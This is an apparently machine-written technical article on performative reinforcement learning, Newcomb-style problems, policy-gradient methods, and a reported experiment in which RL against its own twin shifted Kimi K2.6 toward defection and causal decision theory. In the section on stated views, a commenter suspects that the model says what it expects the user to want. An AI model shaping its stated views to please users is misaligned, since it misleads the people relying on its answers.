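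Suppose there are two stages and the unsafe action is always fatal. The learner mixes equally between two nearly even policies, one leaning toward each action, and survives about a quarter of the time. Changing the action at one stage gains nothing, because each action is safe in half of the episodes. Always taking the first action would raise survival to half of the episodes, although the environment would make that action fatal if the learner actually deployed this policy. The mixture is therefore almost exactly locally stable but not globally stable. Mandal shows that every mixture in this environment has a global gap of at least a sixteenth of the reward for surviving.

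If the transitions vary only within a limited range, a similar algorithm gets close to global stability, and the remaining gap depends on the range. If only the rewards depend on the policy, the gap shrinks to zero. The Newcomb bandit is such a case, and the algorithm converges to two-boxing there, as other no-regret learners do.

### The performative policy gradient

Basu and colleagues aim for optimality instead, in a paper that they posted in December 2025 and revised in February 2026. They split the difference between two policies' rewards into the effect of the environment's response and the effect of the agent's own behavior. For a move from two-boxing to one-boxing, the split is

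V(1, 1) − V(0, 0) = [V(1, 1) − V(1, 0)] + [V(1, 0) − V(0, 0)] = 10 − 5 = 5.

A method that seeks stability considers only the second bracket, which is −5.

Their performative policy gradient theorem covers both effects. It gives the gradient of V(π, π) as the expected sum over time steps, discounted by γ per step, of

A(s, a) × [∇log π(a | s) + ∇log P(s′ | s, a)] + ∇r(s, a).

The advantage A(s, a) is the value of action a in state s minus the average value of the policy's actions there. Multiplying it by the action score, ∇log π, gives the ordinary policy gradient. The transition score, ∇log P, measures how the policy changes the probability of the next state, s′. The last term, ∇r, is the policy's direct effect on the reward.

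One way to apply the theorem to the Newcomb bandit is to average each action's reward over the possible predictions, so that one-boxing pays 10p and two-boxing pays 10p + 5. The action term is −5, as in REINFORCE. The reward derivative is +10 for either action, and there is no transition term. These terms sum to the full gradient, +5.

The prediction can also be modeled as a transition. The agent acts first, and the next state then determines whether the box is full, with probability p, and gives the reward. The order makes no difference because the two draws are independent. This example ignores discounting. The reward derivative is now zero, so the missing +10 has to come from the transition term.

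Whether it does depends on the definition of A. By the usual definition, A depends only on the state and the action, and at p = 0.5 it is −2.5 for one-boxing and +2.5 for two-boxing. PePG, the algorithm that Basu and colleagues derive from the theorem, instead uses the observed return minus the estimated value of the state, which is 7.5 here. The transition score is +2 for a full box and −2 for an empty one.

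| Box | Action | Observed return − 7.5 | Observed version × transition score | Usual A × transition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | One-boxing | +2.5 | +5 | −5 |
| Full | Two-boxing | +7.5 | +15 | +5 |
| Empty | One-boxing | −7.5 | +15 | +5 |
| Empty | Two-boxing | −2.5 | +5 | −5 |
| **Average** | | **0** | **+10** | **0** |

The observed return reflects what was in the box, so using it as A lets PePG recover the +10 and the full gradient of +5. If A is the usual advantage, the transition term averages to zero, leaving only the frozen-predictor gradient of −5. The theorem is therefore correct for this version of the problem only if A stands for the observed quantity. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by deriving a gradient in which the transition derivative is weighted by the immediate reward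 plus the discounted value of the next state.

### PePG in the grid world

Basu and colleagues tested PePG on an 8 × 8 version of the grid world with one follower and γ = 0.9. They ran each method with 20 random seeds for 1,000 iterations, sampling 100 trajectories per iteration. One baseline, RPO-FS, is Mandal and colleagues' repeated retraining method with sampled data. The other, Rank and colleagues' MDRR, delays retraining and reuses data from several earlier deployments. A second version of PePG adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its actions random.

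| Method | Value reached | Change between iterations |
|---|---|---|
| PePG | About 18 | About 10⁻² |
| PePG with entropy bonus | About 11 | About 10⁻² |
| RPO-FS | Near 0 | Below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| MDRR | No notable improvement | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², with occasional drops to near 10⁻¹⁴ |

The last column shows how much the visit frequencies d(s, a) changed from one iteration to the next. RPO-FS was stable throughout and hardly improved. Both versions of PePG started near 0 and were still changing at the end, so 18 may not be the best possible value.

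A value of 18 is hard to interpret because Basu and colleagues list no positive payoffs, and no policy could have a positive value without one. Either the environment also contained a reward that they don't list, or they plotted the values on a different scale. The ranking of the methods is easier to interpret than the values themselves.

Even the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of including the environment's response, because PePG differs from both baselines in many ways, including what it optimizes and how it regularizes. A more direct test would run the same policy-gradient program with and without the two environment terms, but the paper reports no such comparison. MDRR may also have been at a disadvantage, because Rank and colleagues designed it for environments that adjust gradually. Here the follower responds at once, which Basu and colleagues chose as the harder test.

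### The limits of the guarantee

PePG needs the derivatives of the environment's rewards and transition probabilities with respect to the policy parameters. A programmer can work these out in a simulation with a softmax follower, but a learner in an unfamiliar environment would first have to build a differentiable model of how that environment responds.

The convergence proof also assumes that the rewards, the transitions and their derivatives all change smoothly with the policy, which rules out predictors with a cutoff. Even in a smooth environment, it guarantees only that PePG comes within a certain distance of the optimum, and more training does not shrink that distance. For γ = 0, the guaranteed distance is at least 40 in the Newcomb bandit, where the worst policy is only 5 below the best, so every policy satisfies the guarantee. Ascent on the full gradient still finds the optimum in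 this case.

Basu and colleagues note that the leftover error disappears if the policy's influence on the environment fades over time, and they suspect that some error of this kind may be inherent in performative reinforcement learning. They also say that the grid world is the only benchmark for these algorithms, so nobody yet knows how PePG would perform elsewhere.

### Estimating the gradient by perturbing the policy

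Chen and Huang published another method for finding optimal policies in October 2025, two months before PePG appeared. It is a zeroth-order method, meaning that it uses only values of the objective and needs no derivatives of the environment. The program picks a random direction u and estimates the slope in that direction by comparing the policies π + δu and π − δu, each in the environment that responds to it. It then combines the estimates from many directions into a gradient. The Newcomb bandit has only one direction to test, so the method reduces to the earlier comparison of two nearby values of p.

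For each state, the components of u must add up to zero so that the probabilities still sum to 1. The search keeps every probability above a small minimum so that no perturbation makes one negative. Each update moves the policy a fixed fraction of the way toward the policy that puts as much probability as possible on the action with the highest estimated gradient.

According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), related methods can find performatively optimal models in ordinary performative prediction. The paper extends the approach to problems where the optimum moves over time.

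Chen and Huang prove that, if the entropy bonus in the objective is large enough relative to the environment's sensitivity, their search gets as close as desired to the optimum of that objective. Any policy where the search can come to rest is then optimal. For the Newcomb bandit, with payoffs divided by 15 to lie between 0 and 1, the bonus's coefficient must be at least 3.77. With a coefficient of 3.77, the optimum is p = 0.52, which earns 7.61 on the original scale. As with the penalty for retraining, a bonus large enough for the theorem makes the agent choose almost at random. In practice, a much smaller bonus would be enough, because the Newcomb objective has a single peak for any positive bonus, and a small bonus leaves that peak near p = 1.

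The experiment has five states and four actions, and the reward for an action equals the probability that the policy takes it. Under the uniform policy, every action gives a reward of 1/4, whereas a policy that always takes the same action in a given state receives 1 per step. Both methods started from the uniform policy. Repeated retraining stayed there because that policy is stable, while the zeroth-order search found better policies.

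This contrast is partly due to the starting point. At the uniform policy, the effects of small changes cancel and the full gradient is also zero, so exact gradient ascent would have stayed there too. The zeroth-order search left the uniform policy because it always moves the same fraction of the way toward its target, however small the estimated gradient, so even a tiny difference between actions moves it.

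The search ran for 401 iterations, each with 1,000 directions and two evaluations per direction. That is about 800,000 evaluations for a problem with 20 action probabilities. Chen and Huang could calculate each value from a known model. Outside a simulation, each evaluation would require deploying a slightly different policy and waiting for the environment to respond.

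## A language model trained in prisoner's dilemmas against its twin

When a language model plays a game against a copy of itself during training, the policy being trained also produces the environment's response. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With commonly used payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

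In the twin version, both players run the same program on the same input. They cooperate with the same probability p, but each draws its own action.

### The twin as a predictor

The twin acts as a predictor that runs one copy of the agent's program. Its cooperation corresponds to a full opaque box, and the agent's defection to taking the second box. A 2026 LessWrong post, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, points out that the two problems match exactly if defecting gains the same amount against a cooperator as against a defector. With the payoffs above, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the second box would hold more when the opaque box is full.

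Let q be the probability that the twin cooperates. The agent's expected reward is

V(p, q) = 3pq + 0 · p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 4q − p − pq.

Setting q = p gives

J(p) = 1 + 3p − p².

The full gradient, 3 − 2p, falls from 3 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. Because it stays positive, the search ends at mutual cooperation with a reward of 3. If each copy gets credit only for its own action, q stays fixed and the gradient is −(1 + p), which is always negative, so the search ends at mutual defection with a reward of 1.

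### Crediting both copies

As in the standard problem, the missing term is the score of the other draw from the policy. At p = 0.5 the scores are +2 for cooperating and −2 for defecting, and the four outcomes are equally likely.

| Agent | Twin | Agent's reward | Reward × score of agent's action | Reward × score of twin's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | +6 | +6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
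| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | −10 | +10 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| **Average** | | **2.25** | **−1.5** | **+3.5** |

The two averages sum to +2, the full gradient at p = 0.5. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, they are −(1 + p) and 4 − p, which sum to 3 − 2p. In one round of expectation-maximization, the direction of the update also depends on whose actions are used. Starting from p = 0.5, refitting to the agent's own actions lowers p to 1/3, while refitting to both copies' actions raises it to 11/18, or about 0.61.

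A program can get the same result by computing the score for only one copy's action and multiplying it by the sum of both players' rewards. The sum is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating therefore adds 1 to the sum when the twin cooperates and 3 when it defects, an average of p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p, where p is the probability that the twin cooperates.

A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, points out that the problem also disappears if the copies share their random numbers. The twin then always takes the same action as the agent. Cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1, so the action's own score gives a gradient of +2. The comment adds that people don't normally train models this way.

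### Training Kimi K2.6

The LessWrong post reports an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI. The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a single game against another instance with the same weights and the same prompt. Some are stories, such as one about two market vendors who can each hold the standard price or slash it. Others tie the payoffs to an incidental property of the answer, such as whether a haiku mentions a river or whether a number is prime. No prompt contains words like "prisoner", "cooperate", "twin" or "Newcomb", but Kimi reliably recognized the structure of the game.

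Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and a lone cooperator gets −1. A lone defector gets 2 in half of the prompts and 10 in the other half. This difference affects the full gradient but not the policy that the frozen-predictor gradient leads to.

| Lone defector's payoff | J(p) | Full gradient | Full search ends at | Frozen-predictor gradient | Frozen search ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
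| 2 | p | +1 | p = 1, reward 1 | −1 | p = 0, reward 0 |
| 10 | 9p − 8p² | 9 − 16p | p = 0.5625, reward 2.53 | −(1 + 8p) | p = 0, reward 0 |

When a lone defector gets 2, the game is Newcomb's problem with M = 2 and K = 1, with 1 subtracted from every payoff. When a lone defector gets 10, the copies do best by cooperating a little over half the time, because each then has a good chance of being the lone defector. Moving partway from cooperation toward defection on these prompts would therefore raise the average reward, but always defecting would not.

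At each training step, Kimi gave 16 answers to every prompt. The program graded each answer by the points its action would earn, on average, against the other 15. It then subtracted the group's average grade and reinforced the answer in proportion to the difference. This method is a variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO. The researchers trained a small set of added weights (a rank-32 adapter) until the run converged, after 70 steps.

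They preferred this round-robin grading to actual pairings because pairings can give a misleading signal in a small group. Suppose two of four answers cooperate and, by chance, play each other. The cooperators get 1 each and the two defectors get 0, so the update favors cooperation. Under round-robin grading, with a lone-defector payoff of 2, the cooperators average −1/3 and the defectors 4/3.

The post shows Kimi's reasoning about the two vendors at three stages. At steps 1 and 35, the model considered the argument that slashing the price is better whatever the other vendor does, but concluded that an identical copy would match its choice, and held the price. At step 70, it again noted that the vendors were identical, but inferred that both would recognize slashing as the dominant strategy, and slashed the price. The average reward fell during training, which some commenters took as a sign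 of a broken algorithm, but it also fell in the frozen-predictor searches on Newcomb's problem.

### The gradient behind the grades

The design closely matches the frozen-predictor calculation. Training credits each answer with the payoff its action gets against the other answers, but not with the payoff it gives them. The other answers come from the same policy, so they change with it after each update, just as the prediction does when the predictor reads the new policy.

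Subtracting the group's average does not restore the missing term. On prompts where a lone defector gets 2, with p as the parameter, an answer that cooperates instead of defecting lowers its own grade by 1 and raises the other 15 grades by a total of 2. The group's average therefore rises by 1/16. Because the program subtracts that average, the benefit to the other copies counts slightly against cooperating, when it should count in favor. The expected gradient is −1 − 1/16 = −17/16, slightly steeper than the frozen-predictor gradient of −1.

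If all 16 answers take the same action, every grade equals the average and the group produces no update. On a prompt where Kimi cooperated 99% of the time, about 85% of groups would contain no defector. A policy that always cooperated would never change, as with frozen-predictor EM at p = 1. The researchers chose prompts on which Kimi's initial cooperation rate varied, so training had some defections to reinforce from the start.

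The calculation predicts only the model's actions in these games, so it doesn't cover what the model will say about decision theory. Dr. GRPO reinforces the reasoning in an answer along with the action. Arguments from dominance became more likely because they tended to precede defection, and arguments based on the opponent being a copy became less likely. The same weights produce Kimi's answers to philosophical questions, so the change could spread to those answers.

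### Changes in stated views

The researchers asked Kimi which decision theory is correct, without listing options, and took 1,000 samples. After training, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory. Before training, the alternatives it named were mostly functional or updateless decision theory, rather than evidential decision theory itself.

They also used DTBench, a benchmark of 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory. An answer can agree with only evidential decision theory, only causal decision theory, both or neither. After training, 24 answers moved from evidential-only to causal-only and 2 moved the other way, a net shift of 22, or about 32% of the answers that had been evidential-only. One more answer moved from neither to causal-only.

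The Kimi post describes the effect as extending to abstract questions, but the benchmark supports this only weakly. Of the 24 answers that became causal, 3 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, 7 a predictor, 8 several parties and 3 a stag hunt, a game about coordinating on a shared gain. Only 3 were abstract, and both answers that moved the other way were also abstract, so the net change on abstract questions was one answer. The open-ended question is better evidence, as is a question that asks Kimi to choose between the two theories after telling it that users of the forum LessWrong overwhelmingly one-box. On the latter, the share of causal answers rose from 11.8% to 25.4%, with about 1,000 samples for each figure.

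These comparisons are between Kimi before and after training, with no control run that used the same prompts but a different rule for credit, such as the sum of both players' rewards. This makes it hard to separate the effect of rewarding defection from the effect of reasoning about prisoner's dilemmas for 70 training steps. Four of the prompts also include statements that the model's choice has no direct or causal effect on the other player's and that the two choices need not match, which may itself encourage causal reasoning. General damage to the model is a less likely explanation, since it still answered just under 90% of DTBench's capability questions correctly.

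### Stated views and behavior

A model's stated view may not carry over to a slightly different question. When asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, Kimi agreed in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same dilemma, it agreed in none of 20 samples either before or after. In its reasoning, the model tended to persuade itself of the forum's view that cooperation is rational. One commenter doubts that a model has a single preference among decision theories, and suspects that it says what it expects the user to want.

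Defection isn't a clear sign of causal decision theory either. Suppose an evidential reasoner thinks every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It then expects the twin to cooperate with probability 2/3 if it cooperates itself and 1/3 if it defects. With a lone-defector payoff of 2, the expected payoff is 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 for cooperating and 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 for defecting, so it defects too. It would cooperate if it were sure that p is either 0 or 1. The trained behavior is therefore compatible with either theory, and the main evidence that Kimi moved toward causal decision theory is its explanations.

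Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, measured choices instead of attitudes. They gave nine models, including an untrained Kimi K2.6, a prisoner's dilemma that stated how similar the players were, and took ten samples at each similarity level. Kimi defected when the prompt didn't mention similarity or stated it as 0%, and switched abruptly to cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the stated similarity was 80%, and fell to zero at 100% similarity.

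To model such choices, Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium in which a player who considers changing strategy expects a similar player to make the same change with probability b. At b = 0 this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 it is the best policy that both can follow. Applied to the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, the incentive to cooperate slightly more is

−(1 + p) + b(4 − p).

This equals the frozen-predictor gradient when b = 0 and the full gradient when b = 1. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if b is at least 2/3. Giving the trained Kimi the same test would show whether it now needs a higher similarity before it cooperates or ignores similarity altogether, which a change in its DTBench answers can't show.

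### How far the result extends

The researchers present the experiment as showing only that the effect is possible. They simplified the environment and designed the experiment to produce the effect with as few resources as they could. They think it very unlikely that developers will train commercial models in games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. More general training with several agents might create similar pressure toward causal reasoning. Models could receive much more of this training, but the pressure may be weaker and noisier. Developers might also easily override the effect by training for the views they want. The researchers have no good estimate of its size in commercial training.

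Trends in commercial models don't suggest a large effect so far. The post notes that stronger models have been less favorable to causal decision theory. One of DTBench's developers takes this as evidence that AI companies aren't yet doing much of the relevant kind of multi-agent training.

The behavioral half of the result has more support. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models against themselves in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Ordinary GRPO, which credited each player with its own reward, led all of them toward mutual defection, which earns each player 1 per round. In a bargaining game, training on the sum of both players' rewards produced cooperators that earned 49.9 against each other, close to the maximum, but only 17.5 against defectors, which earned 50.6. The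 full gradient has the same weakness, because it optimizes the policy only for play against a twin.

Learning-aware policy gradients address a different kind of response, in which the other player has its own parameters and adjusts them after seeing how the agent plays. The method in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) gives an action credit for its effect on what the other player learns. It produced cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when the training group also included ordinary learners.
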